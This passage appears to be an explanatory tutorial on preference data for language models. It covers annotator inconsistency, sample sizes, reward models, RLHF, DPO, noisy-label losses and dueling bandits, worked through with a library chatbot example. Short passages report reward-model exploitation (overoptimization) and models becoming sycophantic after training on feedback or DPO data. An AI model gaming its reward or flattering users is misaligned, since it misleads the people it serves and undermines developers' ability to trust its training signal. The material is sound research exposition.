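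The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, independently of each other, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The written reasons are stronger evidence, because people defended the losing responses on coherent local, practical or cultural grounds. Many of the library's patrons may similarly find both assistants acceptable and prefer B only slightly.

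One way to keep disagreement in the data is to record the share of annotators who prefer each response. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use these shares as training labels, so a 60–40 split stays 0.6 instead of becoming a win for the more popular response. They also explain that once the data no longer record who made each choice, infinitely many mixtures of people fit them equally well. If 60% of patrons want steps for renewals and 60% want them for reservations, those could be largely the same patrons or quite different ones. The library should therefore store an anonymous patron number with every choice, even if it hasn't decided how to pool different people's preferences.

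### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that many annotators' answers don't reflect preferences. RLHF assumes that people have a preference about a response, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers what people want. Many researchers have questioned the last assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first.

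In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave seemingly random answers. Later experiments found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, they choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". People also interpret the same instruction differently, so "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and comforting to another.

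Ghafouri and colleagues propose treating annotators' answers differently depending on what produced them. They would train only on genuine preferences, exclude or downweight answers with no preference behind them, and treat preferences built on the spot with caution while improving the question. If a confusing task or careless reading produced an answer, they would fix the task or screen the annotators. They accept that some unstable answers are still usable, since training on a weak preference can be reasonable if someone picks a response in 75% of contexts. They propose telling these cases apart by repeating items, rewording them and changing the order. These checks miss one problem they describe, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting will answer consistently.

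Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing sets of ratings. In one of them, PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. These counts don't measure how common the problem is, because they cover only inconsistent cases. Among pairs of nearly identical exchanges, they report that 20% were inconsistent in the main results and 55% in a robustness check on a much larger set.

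In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. There were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

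Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the overall result. Filtering them out flipped the majority's verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

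This test's measure of consistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly selected prompts, and doesn't use repeated items. But requests about privacy range from harmless to serious, so an annotator who carefully told them apart would look inconsistent. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but much weaker evidence that the people removed had no preferences. The researchers leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

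### From ratings to comparisons

Comparisons cancel out changes in an annotator's strictness, so a 15-point change in a rating doesn't mean that a choice would have flipped. A tendency to rate everything as less harmful also has no direct equivalent in a comparison. But with ratings, someone with no opinion about two greetings can give both the same score, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

Wu had 50 crowd workers each make 20 choices between two responses, then explain half of them on a separate page that showed only the chosen response. For four of each person's choices, the page showed the rejected response instead. People failed to object to 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response for being "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

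People can have a preference and still fail to notice a swap. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people's explanations matched the response they had originally chosen, so they remembered their reasons even though they didn't report the switch. Another 21% matched the swapped-in response, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. The responses were short and unfamiliar, and nobody could look back at the pair. The experiment shows that asking people for a reason afterwards is a poor check on their choice. The share of choices they repeated after three days, 68%, is a better guide to how stable comparisons are.

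Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question, and that stable preferences probably lie behind many judgements where one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with contested or unfamiliar questions, such as whether a response is politically neutral. Patrons are likely to have a real preference between a right and a wrong return date, but may be making up their minds as they click when they choose between a short answer and a longer one that are both correct.

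A light version of their checks repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and raises the cost by about the same percentage. They recommend 15–20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify someone who constantly contradicts themselves but not to rank ordinary annotators. An annotator with a 20% flip rate would match about 14 of 20 earlier choices, and one who chooses at random would match about 10. Chance can easily produce that difference, so it makes more sense to pool the repeats and estimate one flip rate for everyone.

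### How many comparisons are enough

The library wants to be fairly sure of noticing if B is better. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the usual approximation. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, the number of comparisons needed is

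n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A 60% win rate has a δ of 0.1, so n is about 196. With 100 comparisons, the library had just over a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and the 95% interval around its result runs from about 50% to 70%. The formula leaves out ties. If 26% of patrons see no difference, the library needs about 265 judgements to get 196 that express a preference.

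If a fraction e of the choices are flipped, the win rate's distance from 50% shrinks from δ to (1 - 2e)δ, so the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 - 2e)².

| Flip rate | Recorded win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 196 |
| 10% | 58% | 307 |
| 20% | 56% | 545 |
| 30% | 54% | 1,226 |

These numbers apply if 60% is the win rate patrons would produce without slips. If 60% is the rate in the recorded choices, it already includes the flips, and 196 comparisons are enough. With a 20% flip rate, the underlying win rate would then be about 67%. If some patrons click at random, the effect is the same as a flip rate of half their share, because half of their clicks land on the right response. If 40% of patrons clicked at random, the library would need 545 comparisons, the same as with a 20% flip rate.

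Anyone who has measured self-agreement can calculate (1 - 2e)² directly, because it equals 2a - 1 when people repeat a share a of their choices. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives 0.36, and dividing 196 by 0.36 gives about 545 again. By the same formula, a "much better" choice counts as 0.48 of a perfect one, and a "slightly better" choice as only 0.17.

The calculation assumes that flips are equally common across all pairs, which is probably wrong. Wu trained small reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed which response one model preferred in 40% of test pairs, while reversing them on the clearest 30% changed it in 23%. The experiment exaggerates the damage because real annotators would mislabel only some of the close pairs, but those are the pairs on which they are most likely to make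 mistakes.

Small differences take many more choices to detect, because halving δ quadruples n. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Six pairs had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%, and a typical one of those would need about 500 choices to detect the difference with 90% power. Tests that find no difference are therefore often too small to detect one.

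Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons before deciding on the full number, but this is risky. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies 731 comparisons at 90% power. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, however, so the number needed could be as low as 70 or arbitrarily large. The library would do better to decide in advance what win rate would justify switching. Its budget of 300 comparisons gives it an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 58%.

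Choosing the requests cleverly helps only in some cases. Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of request, no method does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. But if B's advantage came almost entirely from questions about renewals, the library could find that out with a small first round and then concentrate on those questions.

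The number of people who take part also matters. If each person makes m comparisons, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m - 1)ρ. With ten comparisons each and a ρ of 0.1, it rises from 196 to 372. If people had completely fixed tastes, as in the disagreement row of the first table, ten comparisons from one person would count as one. Lee found almost no correlation between Arena choices on the same prompt, but that check didn't cover choices by the same person.

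### One label per pair or three

Instead of collecting more pairs, the library could ask three people about each pair and take the majority. The majority is wrong when two or three of them flip:

3e²(1 - e) + e³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

Taking the majority of three labels cuts the error from 20% to 10.4%. But a single label is worth (1 - 0.4)² = 0.36 of a perfect one, while the majority of three is worth (1 - 0.208)² = 0.63, or 0.21 per label. To detect a 60% win rate, the library would need 545 labels on separate pairs, or 939 labels if it collected three for each of 313 pairs.

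*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found the same pattern in real labels of emotion and dialogue. A second additional label on an item improved predictions about a third as much as the first. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer.

Two other studies seem to disagree. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also recommends more ratings per item, particularly with measures that look at how people's answers are distributed. The choice of measure probably explains much of the conflict, since one person's rating can't show how people divide over a response. The library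 needs one label per pair to find out whether B wins more often overall, but several per pair to find out which answers its patrons disagree about.

Repeated labels are also worthwhile when new pairs are expensive. At a 20% flip rate, collecting three labels per pair is better value than collecting one if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as judging it. Preparation can cost that much when specialists have to write each request, but the library's requests are free and its responses cost almost nothing. Repeated labels are useful for test sets too, because a developer who looks up individual answers needs each one to be right.

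When several people label the same comparison, it is better to keep every label than only the majority vote. Majority voting reduces mistakes only if people make them independently, and it does not correct a bias they share. It also distorts real disagreement. Suppose that, for every request, 60% of people prefer system B's response to system A's. The majority of three labellers will favour B 65% of the time, and with enough labellers B will win nearly every comparison, even though 40% of people still prefer A.

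To choose a prompt, the library should show each pair once and spread the pairs across as many patrons as it can. To measure the flip rate, it would have to pay annotators to judge the same pairs twice, because patrons won't repeat their questions. About 100 repeated pairs, some in reversed order, would be enough to estimate self-agreement to within about 9 percentage points.

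## Training the model's weights on comparisons

Three hundred comparisons can be enough for the library to tell which of two prompts its patrons prefer. Training the model's weights takes more comparisons, because the model has to learn from past choices what makes a response better, then apply that to requests nobody has judged. RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

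Both usually start from a model that developers have already trained on example responses so that it can answer requests. InstructGPT's examples covered about 13,000 requests, and Meta used 27,540 examples for the chat models it describes in *Llama 2* (2023). Developers then keep a fixed copy, the reference model, and use it to limit how far later training changes the responses.

### Fitting a reward model

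A reward model reads a request and a response and returns a single number, r. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by replacing the last layer, which normally gives next-token probabilities, with one that gives a score. Training then adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = -log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, so σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected)) is the probability the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Minimizing the loss is the same maximum likelihood calculation that produced the utilities of the library's two prompts, except that a neural network now computes the utility from the text.

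Say a person preferred a step-by-step answer to a short one. If the reward model scores the step-by-step answer 1.2 and the short one 0.8, the loss is 0.513. If it scores them 0.8 and 1.2 instead, the loss is 0.913, and training pushes the scores toward the person's preference about 1.5 times as strongly.

Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having annotators rank four to nine responses per request, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one request together prevented the overfitting. Pairs from one ranking also contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking contains at most about 18.5 bits, and its 36 pairs give no more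 information than 18 or 19 independent choices.

The resulting reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of other annotators' choices. The small gap suggests that the models learned something more general than a few people's habits. Accuracy depends heavily on how different the responses are. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of test pairs in which annotators had marked one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

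Meta also used these degrees of preference in training. It subtracted a margin m inside the loss:

loss = -log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected) - m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so the reward model has to score the two responses in those pairs further apart. This recovers some of the information about strength of preference that a plain choice leaves out, and Meta found that it helped mostly on pairs that were already easy to tell apart. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that for its 2022 dataset, Anthropic instead dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

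### Training against the reward model

The second stage of RLHF repeats a short loop:

1. Take a request from a pool. It needs no human label, and InstructGPT's pool had 31,000 requests.
2. Have the current model write a response, or several.
3. Score each response with the reward model and subtract a KL penalty.
4. Change the weights so that responses with better scores than expected become more probable and the others less probable.

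The score after the penalty is

score = r(response) - β log(p(response) / p_ref(response))

where p is the probability of the response under the current model, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a response has a reward of 1.2 and the current model is 55 times as likely to write it as the reference model was. The logarithm of 55 is about 4, so with a β of 0.1 the penalty is 0.4 and the score is 0.8. A response with a reward of 0.9 and an unchanged probability would do better.

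The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to the ones people compared. Without it, the language model may drift towards responses that score well but that people dislike, a problem called overoptimization.

InstructGPT and Llama 2 used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the fourth step. PPO restricts the size of each update and trains an extra network to predict the expected score. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), avoids the extra network by comparing several responses to the same request. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using 16 responses per request.

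This loop gets a lot of training out of each human judgement. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 responses, so its reward model scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses that no annotator had to read. Each round took 330 seconds for the largest model, so the full run took 18 to 37 hours on Meta's hardware. The PPO stage for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 originally.

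| Step | Data | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a reward model | Comparisons | Training one model, which can be smaller than the language model | Weights of any suitable model |
| Sample and score | Requests without labels | Writing many responses and running the reward model on them | Ability to run the current model |
| Update the weights | Nothing further | Training the language model and, with PPO, the extra network | The language model's weights |
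| DPO, in place of all three | Comparisons | Training the language model on existing responses | Its weights, and token probabilities from the reference model |

Memory is often the main obstacle for a small organisation. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB to run at two bytes per weight, but ordinary training takes around 128 GB because the software also stores gradients and running averages. PPO needs more memory still, for a reference model, a reward model and the extra network.

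A common way to save memory is to keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports doing this for a model with 120 billion weights through Tinker, a rented training service. The library could do something similar without buying hardware if it used a model with open weights or one whose owner sells training.

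### What the KL penalty aims for

On average, the loop tries to maximize the following quantity for each request x:

average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from p - β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ p_ref), is the average of log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

The maximum has an exact formula:

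p\*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, take the logarithm of the formula, solve it for r and put the result into the objective. The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) - β KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals p\*.

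Ideal training multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Suppose the library's model has just two possible answers to a question about renewals. It gives the step-by-step answer 30% of the time and the short one 70% of the time, and the step-by-step answer's reward is 0.4 higher. After ideal training, the step-by-step answer's share would depend on β as follows.

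| β | Share of step-by-step answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

A reward difference of 0.4 means that 60% of patrons prefer the step-by-step answer. But with a β of 0.1, the model would give that answer 96% of the time, so the 40% who want a short answer would have to ask for one. RLHF reproduces the split in people's preferences only if β happens to have the right value. At the values developers tend to use, it mostly produces the answers the majority prefers.

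Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses that are 20 tokens long. RLHF avoids computing this sum by sampling responses, while DPO uses algebra to cancel Z(x).

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around. Solved for the reward, it reads

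r(x, y) = β log(p\*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same request, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(βh)

h = log(p\*(chosen|x) / p_ref(chosen|x)) - log(p\*(rejected|x) / p_ref(rejected|x))

The ideal model p\* is unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, p, in its place and adjusts the weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible:

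loss = -log σ(βh)

This is the same loss used to train a reward model, except that a response's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the model before training. The language model acts as its own reward model, and training doesn't require sampling responses from it.

With β set to 0.1, the loss on the comparison where the patron preferred the step-by-step answer starts at -log(0.5), or 0.693, because the model is identical to the reference model and h is 0. After some updates, the chosen answer's log-probability ratio has risen by 4 relative to the rejected answer's. Now βh is 0.4, σ(0.4) is 0.599, and the loss is 0.513. The model's predicted probability of this choice has risen from 50% to 60%.

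Widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by four units multiplies the odds between them by about 55. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token of a 40-token chosen answer about 10% more probable is enough. The chosen answer doesn't have to become more probable, though, since the loss would be the same if its log-probability fell by 3 and the rejected answer's fell by 7.

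The strength of each push is β(1 - σ(βh)). It is 0.05 at the start, 0.04 once h reaches 4, and would be 0.06 if h fell to -4. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get a stronger push. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

If 100 patrons judged this pair and 60 chose the step-by-step answer, the average loss would be lowest when h is about 4, and training would settle there. Real datasets mostly have one choice per pair, and the loss for a single choice keeps falling as h grows, just as the Bradley–Terry estimate grows without limit when one prompt wins every comparison. In practice, h stays limited because the same weights have to fit many pairs at once, including pairs where people chose the other way, and because developers stop training early. The KL penalty in the derivation is thus a weaker safeguard in DPO than it looks.

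Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. It was better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at least as good at summaries and single-turn dialogue. Those models are small by current standards, so the results are stronger evidence of DPO's simplicity than of which method is best for a large model today.

### A separate reward model or none

DPO is the easier choice for a team with a fixed set of comparisons and limited hardware, because it takes one training run on existing text and doesn't require generating responses or maintaining a reward model. A separate reward model takes more resources, but it can score any number of new responses, and developers can test it before relying on it. They can also combine its scores with others. Meta, for example, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and gave priority to the safety score when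 a request was risky or the response looked unsafe.

Meta used rejection sampling for its first four rounds of RLHF. The model writes several responses to each request, the reward model picks the best, and supervised training teaches the model to imitate it. This is easier to run than PPO and still uses the reward model on new responses. One round made the model worse at writing rhyming poems, and Meta fixed this by adding back the best responses from earlier rounds.

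Developers who want a reward model must also choose its type. The models described so far are scalar, meaning they output only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of the responses before scoring them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion weights but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A small team may be better off with a scalar model, particularly as a generative one has to write a paragraph for every judgement.

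### Old comparisons or fresh ones

A fixed dataset is cheap and reusable, but training changes the model's responses. If the library's model starts to write longer instructions than any patron has compared, the reward model can only extrapolate. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy could drop quickly on new kinds of responses, so it collected comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to write the responses. In the next batch, it also paired responses from the new model with responses from the previous one, so the same comparisons tested whether the new model was better.

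DPO has the same problem, since a fixed set of pairs contains none of the trained model's own responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which DPO improved when developers collected new comparisons between rounds or continuously. According to the paper, most projects still collect comparisons in only a few large batches. Continuous collection is hard with human annotators because they would have to keep pace with the training run, and most such experiments use a model as the judge.

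Reweighting old comparisons may recover part of the benefit of collecting new ones, without requiring new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons whose outputs resemble what the model now writes. In one test on summaries of Reddit posts, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 57.0%, and two versions of the correction had win rates of 62.9% and 70.4%. GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training comparisons and judged the final summaries, and the summarizer had only a billion weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with human judges and a larger model.

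The library gets only 10 comparisons a day from patrons, too few for training on fresh comparisons. It could train once on a fixed set, then use a month's 300 comparisons to check whether patrons prefer the result.

### How large to make β

A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, which protects its other abilities and limits the damage from a bad reward model, but the model then learns less from the comparisons. Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

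These values of β don't transfer between projects. The ideal model depends only on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Meta rescaled its rewards before applying the penalty, and a team that skipped this step would need a different β for the same result. In practice, a team can try several values and compare the resulting models on requests kept out of training.

Raising β is also a poor way to keep a model from losing earlier abilities. InstructGPT's scores on reading comprehension and translation tests fell during PPO. Ouyang and colleagues tried a higher β, but it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests they examined. Mixing ordinary internet text into the training worked better.

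Some developers now leave the penalty out. The Nemotron 3.5 Super runs didn't use it, and one raised the model's score on a software engineering benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. However, their rewards came from checks and written criteria, which may be harder to exploit than a reward model fitted to people's choices.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

The ordinary loss makes no separate allowance for labeling mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse of two similar responses fairly often but almost never choose a much worse response. A single misclick on an easy pair can therefore cause a large weight update in the wrong direction.

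If a fraction e of labels are flipped at random, there are several ways to allow for this. The score gap m is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's, and equals βh in DPO.

- Smoothing treats each label as only partly true: loss = -(1 - e) log σ(m) - e log σ(-m).
- A corrected loss subtracts the expected effect of the flips: loss = [-(1 - e) log σ(m) + e log σ(-m)] / (1 - 2e). Averaged over random flips, it equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.
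- A flip-aware loss puts the flips into the prediction: loss = -log(e + (1 - 2e) σ(m)).

Christiano and colleagues used a version of the flip-aware loss in 2017, when they assumed that annotators answered at random 10% of the time.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected response's when e is 20%, the flip rate implied by self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

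| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Ordinary | Smoothed | Corrected | Flip-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 (label looks wrong) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 (no opinion yet) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 3 (label looks right) | 0.05 | -0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The flip-aware loss gives almost no weight to a label that looks like a mistake. This helps if the label is wrong, but it also makes it harder for the model to unlearn an error it learned early. Smoothing pulls the scores back together once the gap exceeds log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, so it stops DPO from widening the gap forever on a pair with a single label. The corrected loss pushes the scores apart harder than the ordinary loss at every gap and never stops, so it needs a lot of data and training has to end early.

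The losses also differ in what they estimate. If step-by-step answers win 60% of recorded choices and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the win rate without flips would be 67%. With enough data, the corrected and flip-aware losses both give 67%. Smoothing guards against overconfidence but doesn't correct for the flips, and its estimate of 56% is further from the truth than the 60% from the ordinary loss.

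All three need a decent estimate of e and assume that flips are random and equally common on every pair. They do not correct a bias that annotators share. The library also should not treat labels from patrons who really want short answers as flipped, because the corrected and flip-aware losses would then exaggerate the majority's preference. If slips are rare, or the library can remove careless annotators first, the ordinary loss is probably good enough.

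### How many comparisons projects have used

| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 2020 | 176,625 | People |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 requests, each with 6–36 pairs | People |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 2022 | 166,353 | People |
| Meta, for Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | People |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 | 2025 | About 40,000 | People |
| Olmo 3, DPO stage | 2025 | 260,000 | AI models |

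InstructGPT's 33,000 requests produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, a good deal more than the 30,000 single comparisons in the library's budget, but the library also has a much narrower task. Meta's dataset is the largest of those that people judged. Lambert puts the price of a human preference in 2026 at $1 to $10, so collecting the dataset again would cost $1.4 million to $14 million. Meta found that its reward models were still improving as the data grew, even at 1.4 million comparisons.

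### The part human comparisons play now

InstructGPT and Llama 2 relied on human comparisons for nearly all of their reinforcement learning. In the training described in lab reports from 2025 and 2026, a large share of the reward comes from programs that check answers, for example by running tests on code or comparing a result with a known solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever the task permits. They cost almost nothing to run, give the same score every time and have fewer exploitable weaknesses than a learned reward model. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so training for it still uses human preferences.

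NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on checkable rewards, then with RLHF, then on checkable rewards again. The checkable stages used about 350,000 tasks, nearly all of which a program could grade. The RLHF stage used the HelpSteer3 comparisons from Wang and colleagues, some of the roughly 140,000 votes by chatbot users in a public collection, and some synthetic safety data.

NVIDIA used these comparisons to train a generative reward model rather than Nano itself. The reward model then judged Nano's own responses in pairs. Comparing every pair among the 16 responses to a request would have taken 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. The reward model judged each response twice, once in each position, and NVIDIA averaged the two scores. For another model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA reused the data and the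 same kind of reward model but compared every pair.

By June 2026, NVIDIA was using human feedback more narrowly. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it trained more than ten specialist models and then taught a single model to imitate all of them. RLHF was the main training method only for the chat specialist, although NVIDIA also mixed it into the training of the instruction-following specialist to keep its responses helpful. NVIDIA reports that larger language models got better at exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models, so it built a reward model from Ultra itself.

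*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek went further and gave up scalar reward models altogether. Programs grade the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the language model judges responses against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains the model's judging and writing together. The company says this works with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't say how many.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used no human comparisons in its main preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised training, then DPO, then training with checkable rewards, and reports that the last stage helped more after DPO than without it. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the DPO pairs matched a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, and the strong model's response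 was always labelled as better. GPT judged another 125,000, and 10,000 covered longer conversations. Such pairs are easy to produce, but they can teach a model behaviour that their makers didn't intend. The 7-billion-weight version sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it.

People also label outputs to test reward models. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) used a generative reward model on 25,000 tasks that rules couldn't grade reliably, and built a human-annotated benchmark to test that model. A few thousand careful labels can be enough for such a test, while training a reward model from scratch may take hundreds of thousands.

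The companies with the strongest closed models publish much less about their methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the few detailed accounts. OpenAI combined many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked a response, and how heavily it counted each one shaped the result. An update in April 2025 added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped make ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI also used side-by-side preferences from a small group of users to decide whether to release a new model, much as the library uses comparisons to choose a prompt.

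If the library trained a model today, it could divide the work the same way. A program can check a return date against the catalogue or test whether a renewal link works. The library could then use patrons' comparisons only for matters that no program can settle, such as how much detail to give, and would need fewer comparisons.

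## Choosing the best of a set of prompts by comparisons

Suppose the library has written several system prompts, can't change the model's weights, and can collect at most 300 comparisons. Testing every prompt against every other leaves fewer comparisons for each pair as the number of prompts grows, because K prompts make K(K - 1)/2 pairs. Four prompts make six pairs, with 50 comparisons each, while ten prompts make 45 pairs, with six or seven each. To detect a 60% win rate in all 45 pairs, the library would need about 196 comparisons per pair, or 8,820 in total, which its patrons would take more than two years to provide.

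Most of that effort would go into comparisons that don't help find the best prompt. Once a prompt has lost badly to several others, its exact rank doesn't matter. The library should instead use the earlier results to choose each new comparison. This is the dueling bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") because a gambler with several machines has to find the best one while paying to play. In the classical version, every try returns a score. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) describes the dueling version, in which the feedback is a noisy preference between two options. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists prompt-selection methods of both kinds.

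### What counts as the best prompt

Suppose the library adds prompt C, which makes the model answer in one sentence and offer the steps on request, and prompt D, which makes it reply with a link to a help page. With unlimited comparisons, the win rates might be as follows, where each cell shows how often the row's prompt beats the column's.

| | A | B | C | D | Rivals beaten | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
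| A | – | 40% | 55% | 47% | 1 | 47% |
| B | 60% | – | 45% | 80% | 2 | 62% |
| C | 45% | 55% | – | 56% | 2 | 52% |
| D | 53% | 20% | 44% | – | 1 | 39% |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every rival more than half the time. This table has none, because B loses to C, C loses to A, and A loses to B. A Copeland winner is an option that beats the most rivals, and here B and C tie with two each. With four prompts and no Condorcet winner, there is always a tie for the most wins unless some pair splits exactly 50–50. The six pairs produce six wins, and no prompt can have three, so if only one prompt had two wins, the total would be at most five.

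Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, break these ties by average win rate. This rule would select B, even though C beats B directly. B is also the safer choice if the library currently uses A, since B beats A in 60% of comparisons, while C beats A in only 45%.

A cycle like this can arise even when every patron is consistent. If a third of patrons rank the prompts B, A, C, another third C, B, A, and the rest A, C, B, then two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. Real results may still have a clear winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) includes a table of Chatbot Arena win rates on image tasks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats every other model. But versions of one prompt are probably closer to each other than different models are, so a cycle could appear more easily among them. The paper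 also notes that some comparisons cost more because large models are more expensive to run. Similarly, a prompt that asks for long answers takes more computing and more reading.

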